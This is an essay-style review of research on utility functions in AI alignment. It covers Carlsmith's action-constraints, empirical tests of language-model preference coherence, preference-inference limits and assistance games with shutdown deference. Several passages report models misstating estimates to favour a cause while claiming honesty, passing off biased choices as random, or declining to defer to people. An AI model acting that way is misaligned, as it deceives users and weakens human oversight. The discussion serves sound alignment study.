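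Under this pressure, a system barred from one harmful method may find another that is nearly as harmful but not prohibited. For example, an AI that will not lie might take control without lying. It is also hard to decide how much weight the AI should give honesty. If it gives honesty too little weight, a large enough gain will outweigh it, but if it gives honesty absolute weight, it may become so obsessed with the tiny chance of saying something false that it is useless. These problems can arise even if the AI does not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

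The limits Carlsmith has in mind apply to actions rather than outcomes. An AI with a rule against lying checks whether its next action would be a lie. It doesn't try to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells over time, so it will refuse to lie now even if refusing means that it tells five lies later. A utility function that stays fixed over time doesn't describe such an agent well. One can instead describe the agent as having a new function at each moment, which gives great weight to not lying at that moment. Carlsmith thinks the coherence theorems don't forbid this, since time does not appear in them.

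*Foom and Doom 2* raises a difficulty for rules of this type that also does not rely on coherence theorems. An AI that wants to save human lives will build successors that want the same, because they will help it do so. An AI that only refuses to commit murder itself has no similar reason to build successors that refuse. Preferences about outcomes therefore tend to spread from one generation of AI to the next, while an AI's preferences about its own conduct need some extra mechanism to spread. Carlsmith answers this kind of worry by arguing that building an unsafe successor is also misconduct, and that training good enough to prevent other misconduct could plausibly prevent this too. Whether he is right will matter a great deal if AI systems come to design their successors with little supervision.

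Carlsmith mainly responds to another argument for danger, from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems a mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system that pursued such drives to the limit would create a world with almost nothing humans value. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay in November 2025, shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, thinks the drives may well be strange, and accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimization of slightly wrong goals would be disastrous. But he argues that an AI needs exactly the right goals only if people intend to let it optimize the future without correction, and that an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power can be safe with goals that are much less exact.

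An image classifier can recognize cats reliably without seeing them as people do, and Carlsmith thinks something similar could hold for safe conduct. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI is dangerous only if it encounters cases where the two concepts differ and its behavior there is catastrophic rather than just odd. On this view, a safe AI's mind need not resemble either a human mind or the idealized agent.

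It does require people to predict how the AI will act in situations where it could do great harm, which they cannot safely test. Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make such predictions harder and do not rule out an AI that behaves well in training to mislead its developers. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with alien motives could be safe, but considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in systems smarter than humans.

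## Do today's AI systems behave like expected-utility agents?

How strongly competition pushes AI systems towards coherence is an empirical question, and language models are easy to test. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, change the order of the options, and sometimes see the probability it assigns to each answer. So far, a utility function predicts most of models' choices between pairs of outcomes. But the ranking of outcomes it implies can shift with irrelevant details, and often has no visible effect on how well a model performs.

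### Fitting a utility function to a model

The usual method follows *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the options, because models sometimes favour one letter whatever it stands for. For each pair, this gave them the percentage of times the model chose one option over the other.

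They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² instead of a fixed number. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a close relative of the Boltzmann formula that developers apply to human raters.

Suppose three outcomes have means of 1.0, 0.4 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the first over the second 73% of the time and the second over the third 66% of the time. It also predicts that the model will choose the first over the third 84% of the time, even if that pair was never tested. Researchers test the fit by holding back some pairs and checking how often the formula correctly predicts which option the model prefers. High accuracy means that a single ranking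 also predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

Mazeika and colleagues report results for 18 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families and 5 proprietary models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2). The more capable a model was, the better a utility function fitted its choices. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of trios of outcomes. These models also valued a lottery, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, closer to the average utility of its prizes than smaller models did. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

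A forced choice cannot show that a model's preferences are complete, because it doesn't let the model respond that it can't compare the options. If the model answers "A" regardless of the order of the options, averaging over the two orders records a 50/50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They point out that averaging makes the utility function fit better, but it might do so just as well if the model had a preferential gap. Thornley's test of slightly improving one option could distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

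The evidence so far supports only the reading of utility as a summary of choices. Mazeika and colleagues also offer some evidence that utilities describe something inside the model. They could predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activations using simple linear formulas, and the predictions were better for larger models. This shows that the activations contain information about utility, but on the functionalist view that Dietrich and List draw on, that information would count as a preference only if it also helped cause the model's actions.

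### How stable is the ranking?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested transitivity without averaging first. They used one-sentence stories, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The model had to choose the worse of two violations. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 12 complete sets of choices. The five models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

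A single ranking fitted the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets. No model's choices fitted one in all 12 of its sets, and GPT-5.2 had the most, with 10. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Even when a model was allowed to switch between several rankings, only 13 sets fitted such a mixture.

Still, 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. If a model chose at random within each pair, about one set in 416 would fit a ranking. The test is also demanding, because a single cycle among a set's 35 trios makes the set fail. If each trio had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail, not very far from the 40% Wasson and colleagues observed. Their result therefore conflicts less with the low cycle rate in *Utility Engineering* than it first appears.

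The effect of presentation order is harder to reconcile with expected-utility behavior. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and severity level, swapping the order of the two stories changed the model's ranking or the preference cycles that prevented a ranking. At one severity level, the swap moved physical harm from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking of violations.

Averaging can hide this kind of instability. Suppose that with one order of presentation a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. With the other order it picks B over A 60% of the time, C over B 60% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time. The model's preferences form a cycle in both orders. Yet on average it picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each 65% of the time, which ranks A first, B second and C third. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all 12 sets,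 four of the five models had a ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Since Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders before they fit utilities, some of the coherence they report could come from the averaging.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenge the earlier result more directly. They took 100 of its outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. The versions of an outcome about an illness, for example, might run from slight relief to full recovery. They then compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. A coherent model might always choose the illness outcome or never choose it, but it should not choose a better version less often than a worse one.

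On average, only 59.5% of the comparisons passed this test from the bottom of the ladder to the top. The models could distinguish better versions from worse ones, picking the better of two about 97% of the time when shown both side by side. Position on the ladder also predicted held-out choices well. So a fitted utility function can predict unseen choices accurately even when the preferences contain many reversals.

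Even a small dip at any of the test's six steps counts as a failure, but a model that ignores the differences between versions still passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the top score, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically clear upward trend, so some of its successes may be choices that never changed.

Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that coherence grows with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. The GPT-5.4 gains are consistent with *Sparks of Rationality*, which found that models that reason first comply better with the axioms. Size is an imperfect measure of what a model has learned, since developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Wasson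 and colleagues turned reasoning off for all their models, so their figures may understate how well the same models would do with it on.

Models look much more rational when the options are simple. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and all twelve models were averse to risk, though to different degrees. The order of a model's preferences was fairly stable, but moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value the model gave it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two.

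Expected utility theory needs the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Rosa's assistant, for example, could not have evaluated her gamble without them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' estimates of such gaps, measured in dollars, are consistent. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most 300 dollars for one flight and 380 for another, and both cost 250. A consistent model should also estimate that the second flight could cost 80 dollars more before the traveller became indifferent. Ford and colleagues asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. They found large inconsistencies that remained after they averaged repeated answers, and no single utility function fitted the numbers.

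This experiment tests a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, not the model's own preferences. A model could have coherent preferences and still be bad at guessing a traveller's. The result also depends on the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to the traveller at every price. The result matters most for assistants that infer a person's utility function from a description and act on it. If an assistant asked a model how much salary Rosa would give up to stay with her father, the assistant's advice could depend on how it phrased the question.

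### A ranking without a motive

A ranking matters for safety mainly if the system acts on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models act on their rankings: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities in four domains. Three were about saving lives, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was about political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and accuracy was at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

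Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the paired entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

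Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so this is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. When Zhou and Ackerman instead added a direct appeal to work hard, the entry won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced entries that won 61.2% of comparisons.

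The success of the direct appeal shows that the models could write better essays and that the judges could tell. Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out several other explanations. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and a promise to save 1,000 lives worked no better than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either.

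The experiment distinguishes having a coherent ranking of outcomes from being motivated to bring them about. Most people would prefer a stranger's train to arrive on time, and would say so whenever asked, but few would work harder to make it happen. Rosa, by contrast, might give up a job for her father's safety. The models' rankings in this experiment resemble the preference about the train. They summarize choices between stated outcomes well, but they do not fit the view that a utility is a state of mind that explains an agent's behavior more generally.

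The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, in which case a real motive might not show. Another of Zhou and Ackerman's experiments partly addresses this doubt. When the prize was a harmful outcome, entries beat those written with no prize only 40.5% of the time, so the promised outcome could affect the work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop might be a learned reaction to such topics. They also did not test the strongest models because of the cost.

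### Values that do affect behaviour

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found effects that Zhou and Ackerman did not. Their experiments included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In one task, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause.

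In one example, only an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was giving its honest view. Qwen3.6 wrote openly that it should aim for the good side.

The difference from the writing competition may come from how directly the model controls the outcome. In the bet, a small change to one number determines where the money goes, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning. The bet also sets a good cause against a bad one, while the competition often offered two good outcomes, such as saving people from two different countries.

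In tasks like the bet, Betley and colleagues infer the model's values from the behaviour they are trying to explain, so "the model values the good cause" is a plausible hypothesis, not an independent measurement. Another task avoids this problem by asking models how much they liked various leisure activities and, separately, asking them to pick at random between two activities for a user who could not decide. Several models more often picked the activities they had rated highly, and mostly presented the picks as random. The reported preferences therefore seem to influence a choice they should not affect, which is the best support in these experiments for treating a model's preferences as states that help to cause its behaviour. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which suggests that the null result for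 writing may not hold for every kind of work.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found similarly mixed results using three games in which private gain conflicts with a shared good. Preferences estimated from standard economic questionnaires did not consistently predict how the language models played. But a utility function fitted to play in one game helped predict play in the others, provided that the fit also allowed for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random lapses. Questionnaires may therefore be a poor way to measure the utilities that guide a model's play. However, the researchers gave the models personas with particular priorities, and these instructions may explain some of the stability across games.

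### Did training put the coherence there?

Mazeika and colleagues tested chat models, which developers commonly train with a reward function fitted to people's choices. A sceptic could say that this training produced the utility function the researchers found.

Training can change how a model makes choices. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on pairs not used in training rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to take a chosen attitude to risk. In the most suggestive comparison, by Ajayi and colleagues, the base version of GLM-4.5, which has learned only to predict text, passed their ladder test 10.1% of the time, while the fully trained version without reasoning passed 79.5% of the time.

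That comparison is not entirely fair, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the base version by the probabilities it gave to each answer and the other by the answers it produced, which might not reflect a tiny dip in probability. The base version did well on a looser measure, showing a clear upward trend in 87.4% of comparisons. It had already learned much of the difference between better and worse outcomes from ordinary text, and later training may have made its choices more decisive. Preference training alone also doesn't explain why the fit improved with capability among the chat models in *Utility Engineering*.

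The objection does weaken these results as evidence that capable systems become coherent because incoherence puts them at a disadvantage. A more capable model might be more coherent only because it is better at learning whatever its developers teach it. In that case, its coherence could fail in situations unlike its training, and different training could produce a capable model that is not coherent.

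### Steady pursuit or a hot mess?

Much of the worry about misaligned AI concerns systems that pursue the wrong goal steadily over a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether failures look like this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average result, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts at the same task. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

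Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on exam questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to err less consistently on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

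The error-incoherence measure can't by itself show that an agent lacks a steady goal, because an agent with a steady goal can still produce scattered results. An archer with shaky hands may aim at the same spot every time and still miss in all directions. The measure is also the share of a model's error that comes from random mistakes, so it rises when the model stops making systematic mistakes, even if random ones stay just as common.

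Benchmarks for long tasks also make it hard to separate an agent's aims from its skill. He, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *YC-Bench*, had twelve models run a simulated startup for a year. Only three consistently finished with more than their initial $200,000, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. One common failure was taking on too much at once. *Push Your Agent* (2026) reports that even strong agents have trouble continuing until they have met a high numerical target. These look like failures to carry out a goal rather than signs of a different goal. They are evidence against calling the agents good maximizers, but little evidence of what the agents prefer.

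A small, steady bias can also accompany a lot of random error. In the giraffe task, individual estimates vary, but across many attempts they lean towards the answer that helps the good cause. Betley and colleagues found this by comparing large numbers of answers to prompts that differed only in which side of the threshold helped. Someone who checked only whether the bias or the random error was larger could miss the bias, which is the part that most resembles a goal.

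### Should developers make models more coherent?

These experiments provide evidence about utilities as summaries of choices or as states of mind, but they can't establish the normative claim that AI systems ought to have coherent preferences. Ajayi and colleagues argue for that claim because nobody can trust a system whose choice in one situation reveals nothing about its choice in a similar one. They suggest using tests like theirs as a training signal. Wasson and colleagues are less committed to a single preference ranking. They think one may suit high-stakes work that follows a protocol, but that a system with many users may need to accommodate several.

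Trust requires predictability, but a system can be predictable without maximizing expected utility. An assistant that never reads Rosa's private messages is predictable in that respect, whether or not its other choices fit a utility function. A model with Thornley's proposed preferential gap about shutdown could pass the ladder test, but a training signal that rewarded decisive answers would remove the gap by pushing the model to choose.

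## Do human values fit in a utility function?

Developers also push people to choose when they ask which of two responses is better and accept no third answer. If developers then treat the reward function fitted to those choices as a record of what people want, they assume that people's values have the form of a utility function and that choices show which one.

### What an even split means

For two options A and B, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

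P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [U(A) − U(B)])),

so for a given β only the gap between the two utilities matters.

Suppose someone chooses between A and B many times and picks each half the time. The developer infers that A and B have equal utility, since the model gives 50% only when the utilities are equal. The developer then adds a bonus to A that is worth one unit of utility, judging by the person's other choices. With β = 1, the model predicts that the person will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%.

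An indifferent person should respond roughly like this, but Rosa has a preferential gap. If an assistant made her choose between the job and staying with her father on twenty different days, she might choose each ten times, and she might split about the same way after the firm added 1,000 dollars to the salary.

An even split in forced choices doesn't show its cause, which could be one indifferent person, one person who can't compare the options, or two groups of raters who firmly disagree.

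The bonus works like Thornley's test for a preferential gap, but it doesn't prove that Rosa has one. A developer who sees her choices stay near 50% might conclude that she doesn't care about money. Offering her the same job with and without the bonus would refute this, because she would take the bonus every time. The model would be wrong too, since it assigns a utility difference of one unit in both comparisons and so predicts that she would turn down the bonus 27% of the time. But the developer could keep a single utility function by supposing that Rosa chooses more erratically when the options are very different. Choices alone don't show whether she can't compare the two lives or compares them badly. To find out, the developer at least has to let her say that she can't choose.

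### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect gaps like Rosa's when a person's values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures them. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. The options may be good and bad in such different ways that it makes no sense to call either better. They also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate a person's preferences.

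Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. If so, there are no correct weights to discover, and no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

That follows if Berlin was right, but Spizzirri treats Berlin's view as a condition in one place and as established in others. Philosophers who think there is only one basic value, such as happiness, reject it. Having many values is not enough to rule out a utility function. Rosa might care about her father, her work and her friends for quite separate reasons and still have a settled view of every trade-off between them. A utility function with a term for each value could then represent her. Such a function fails only if some of the trade-offs have no answer.

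A sceptic could also attribute Rosa's hesitation to ignorance. She doesn't know how her father would take to a new home, and uncertainty that large could easily outweigh 1,000 dollars. The choice between two countries is harder to explain this way, since the person may know exactly what each one offers.

Much of the alignment literature does not address this problem. Smart and colleagues scored 90% of the papers they reviewed as treating values as measurable, by which they meant that values can be turned into data with almost no loss of precision. Their annotators agreed on this question more often than on any other.

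### The reasons behind a preference

A preference ranks one option above another without including the reason. Philosophers call such a concept thin. Thick concepts, such as "loyal" or "cruel", both describe and evaluate. Calling an act cruel, for example, condemns it and also says something about what happened. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from thick judgements. If so, a utility function records the preferences a person has reached but omits the judgements they would need to deal with a new case.

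Suppose a friend suggests that Rosa take the job and bring her father to live with her in the new city. This may solve her problem if she thinks loyalty means looking after him herself, but not if she thinks it means keeping her promise that he can stay in his own house. Either idea of loyalty could have produced the 0.7 she gave to staying, so the assistant can't tell from that number what she would think of the suggestion.

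An engineer might make loyalty a feature of each option and learn how much weight Rosa gives it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this but think it oversimplifies. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, a person has to work out what someone else is trying to do and whether the action served that aim. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options under each concept, combines these evaluations where possible, and then chooses. The second stage can leave some options unranked. They offer this as a direction for research rather than a tested account of how people decide.

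Preferences can also reflect things other than values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that addiction, passing fads and social pressure shape choices too. Someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or other people's expectations. Economists have tried to exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others propose "laundered" preferences, corrected for bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice and how much a person must know to count as fully informed, and that preferences themselves don't settle these questions. Even choosing which comparisons to put to a person requires some idea of what that person might value.

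This is a good argument against inferring values directly from choices, but a weaker one against utility functions, because the preferences that remain after someone has made the necessary judgements might satisfy all four axioms.

Preferences also change. If Rosa changes her mind only because she learns more about her father's illness, the assistant can aim at what she would want if she were well informed, and a fixed utility function may still describe that. The harder case is a change in what she values that corrects no mistake. After five years of caring for her father, she might care less about her career than she does now. The theory doesn't tell the assistant which Rosa to serve. If it serves the later one, it could do well by steering her towards wants that are easy to satisfy. If it averages over her past, present and future selves, someone has to choose the weights. (Preferences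 that people form under oppression raise further questions, which come up later.)

Similar trouble arises when preferences depend on context. A developer can make the reward a function R(s, c) of both the situation s and the context c, such as the task the user has set. But a system that adds up its reward across contexts has a reason to prefer some contexts, and might persuade its user to set easier tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extending Thornley's shutdown proposal so that the system has complete preferences within any fixed sequence of contexts and preferential gaps between different sequences. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such a system at scale.

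### Telling goals from mistakes

Now suppose that Rosa does have a single, fixed utility function. An assistant that watched her every move still couldn't identify it without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by separating what a person wants from how the person turns wants into action. Let R be the person's reward function, and let p, the "planner", be whatever converts R into behaviour, with all its biases and blunders. The observed behaviour π then satisfies

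p(R) = π.

The assistant sees π and has to work backwards to two unknowns. For any R at all, some p produces exactly the behaviour observed. Rosa's life so far, for instance, fits each of these explanations:

| What Rosa wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Above all, her father's safety | She plans sensibly, with ordinary human biases |
| The exact opposite | She reliably does whatever serves her wants worst |
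| To do precisely what she does | She takes whichever action pays most at once |
| Nothing | She follows fixed habits that ignore her wants |

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the assistant already knows what the person would do in every situation. Rosa can't settle the matter by telling the assistant what she wants either, because what she says is more behaviour, and every explanation in the table can account for it.

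The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged,

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

and adds only a few symbols to the program. On this measure, the theory that Rosa wants her father safe and the theory that she wants the opposite are about equally simple.

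Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the habit theory may be simpler than either. It needs little beyond a description of what Rosa does, whereas the sensible explanation also has to specify her biases, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and errors must quantify such quirks. All of Armstrong and Mindermann's claims about simplicity assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. But their objection doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the reversal is enough to support it.

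Nobody seriously believes that Rosa wants her father to come to harm. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and ask where that confidence comes from. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Behaviour alone can't establish either, so people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think a machine will need some too.

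The Boltzmann model supplies one. With β above zero, a person picks the better option more often than the worse one, which rules out a perverse Rosa. But it allows only random errors. Suppose that every month for two years Rosa means to arrange a week's break from caring but never makes the call. Under the model, each month is further evidence that she doesn't want a break.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more forgiving assumption called resource rationality, on which many apparent errors come from a sensible use of limited time and attention. Rosa may never make the call because arranging cover takes planning and she is exhausted by evening. An assistant that takes these limits into account can infer that she does want a break. It can also give more weight to choices she has thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think resource rationality might avoid the problem that rules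 out relying on simplicity.

Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this approach and thought it extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. That objection applies to theories on which our biases were optimal for our ancestors, but it has less force against a model of how much planning Rosa can manage in an evening. Still, resource rationality doesn't refute the theorem, because it is itself the kind of assumption about human error that a machine needs, according to the theorem. It could also be wrong about mistakes that come from guilt or fear.

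Someone who described Rosa's values as a set of principles and tried to infer them from her behaviour alone would face the same difficulty, so the theorem is not a special problem for utility functions either.

### What an assistant cannot doubt

Assistance games are supposed to keep an AI modest by leaving it unsure of the person's utility function. Spizzirri objects that doubt about which utility function a person has is different from doubt about whether the person has one, and the standard game can represent only the first kind of doubt.

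Suppose Rosa's assistant starts with three equally likely hypotheses: she values staying 0.1 more than the job, the job 0.1 more than staying, or both equally. Let β be 10, and suppose she answers ten times each way because she can't compare the two. The probability the assistant assigns to equal value rises from 33% to 85%, and after fifty answers each way it exceeds 99.9%. All three hypotheses are false, yet the assistant is now almost certain of one of them and would accept the job on her behalf for one extra dollar.

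Certainty also removes the assistant's reason to ask. In the version of the game that researchers use to study shutdown, the AI can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then decides. Suppose the assistant is sure that accepting the job is worth 0.8 to Rosa and staying 0.7, but expects her to choose wrongly 27% of the time. Asking her is then worth

0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.7 = 0.773,

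which is less than 0.8, so it accepts without asking. If it thinks instead that accepting could equally well be worth 0.8 or 0.5, accepting is worth 0.65 on average and doing nothing 0.70. Asking is worth about 0.72, even allowing for her mistakes.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, from December 2025, connects this result to forced choices. It models a person as having two utility functions. Rosa, for example, might have one for her father's care and one for her career. When one option is better for his care and the other is better for her career, she has no preference. If she is forced to choose, she weighs the two, but the weights vary between occasions. She then looks to the AI like someone with one utility function who makes mistakes, although she is fully rational. An AI that is certain of her utilities will therefore never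 defer to her.

If two options differ by Δ₁ in care and by Δ₂ in career, the apparent noise in Rosa's choice between them is proportional to |Δ₁ − Δ₂|, so it is large when care and career pull in opposite directions. Suppose staying scores 1 on care and 0 on career, and the job scores 0 on care and 1 on career. Rosa's weight on care averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so she picks each option half the time. If a bonus raises the job's career score to 1.05, she still picks it only about 55% of the time. But she always prefers the job with the bonus to the same job without it, whatever her weight on care. The Boltzmann model, with its constant β, could not fit this pattern.

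The paper then changes the game so that the person can decline to rank two options and the AI learns several utility functions. In a simulation with 100 such choices, the AI recovered the general shape of two hidden utility functions, though the simulated person followed exactly the rule the AI assumed. In the changed game, if the person is rational, no other action is better than deferring on every utility function, whether or not the AI is certain.

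The guarantee doesn't require the assistant to ask Rosa when she is torn, because acting for her can also be an option that no other option beats. The paper adds that the AI takes no action in such cases, and predicts that an AI with several functions to learn will be more uncertain and so defer more often. If Rosa also makes real mistakes and the assistant is certain of her utilities, it still has no reason to defer. The guarantees can also fail if she and the assistant hold different beliefs about the world, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

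Still, this only partly answers Spizzirri. Researchers can make an assistance game allow for doubt about a single utility function by widening the set of hypotheses the AI considers. But they can't remove every assumption about the form of a person's values, because an AI can only learn what its hypotheses allow for.

### Decisions still have to be made

Defenders of utility functions can also say that a false model can still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this for narrow tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to trade price against quality or time against comfort, and a single scale serves them well. Much training from human feedback is similarly narrow, such as judging how well a response follows an instruction. A developer who mistakes a gap for indifference in these cases does little harm. If the same mistake were made about Rosa, she could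 lose a career or her father could lose his home. The accuracy the model needs depends on what people let the system do with the number.

For harder choices, a developer can keep much of the mathematics but replace the single utility number with an interval. If Rosa values staying at somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, the assistant can still recommend a gamble worth 0.95 and reject one worth 0.4. The developer can also use separate utilities for care and career, which lets the assistant rule out any plan that is worse than another on both.

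Spizzirri thinks that such methods only postpone the problem. After discarding the inferior options, the system must still choose among the rest. It can apply a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. A defender of utility functions could use the same argument to conclude that everyone eventually needs a common scale.

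That conclusion doesn't follow. Rosa will either take the job or stay, but one decision doesn't create an exchange rate between her father's care and her salary. She could decide by tossing a coin and still have no answer to how much a slightly higher salary would be worth. By following Petersen's rule, she can also keep the gaps in her preferences without being vulnerable to money pumps. Her assistant doesn't have to ask her about everything, because it can reject the plans that are worse for both her father's care and her salary and bring her the few that remain.

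Spizzirri's objection is stronger when a decision can't wait. One of Spizzirri's examples is content moderation, which has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. A system that reviews thousands of posts an hour must have some policy for trading these off, even if nobody has written it down. Even if Berlin was right that no set of weights is uniquely correct, some are plainly wrong, such as one that would leave up a credible death threat to avoid a tiny loss of free expression. The developer has to choose among the rest, and a person's past choices may not show which to use.

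## Can a utility function represent care and dependence?

A content moderation system weighs values its developers have already listed. Feminist philosophers and economists criticize both the list and the agent who is supposed to use it. In their view, the idealized rational agent has had no childhood, looks after nobody and will never need help, because the theorists who designed it treated one kind of man's life as normal. Rosa's decision is mostly about the things this agent lacks.

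### Men like mushrooms

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked readers to imagine men who had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another. Scientific American's *Mushroom Men* (2013) describes them as self-sufficient and never dependent in any way. In *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, the philosopher Seyla Benhabib objects that the image leaves out the women who bear and raise every man. She distinguishes seeing someone as a "generalized other", with the same rights and duties as everyone else, from seeing them as a "concrete other", with a particular history, attachments and needs. An agent who saw people only as generalized others could know that Rosa's father has a right to decent treatment, but not that an unfamiliar kitchen would frighten him.

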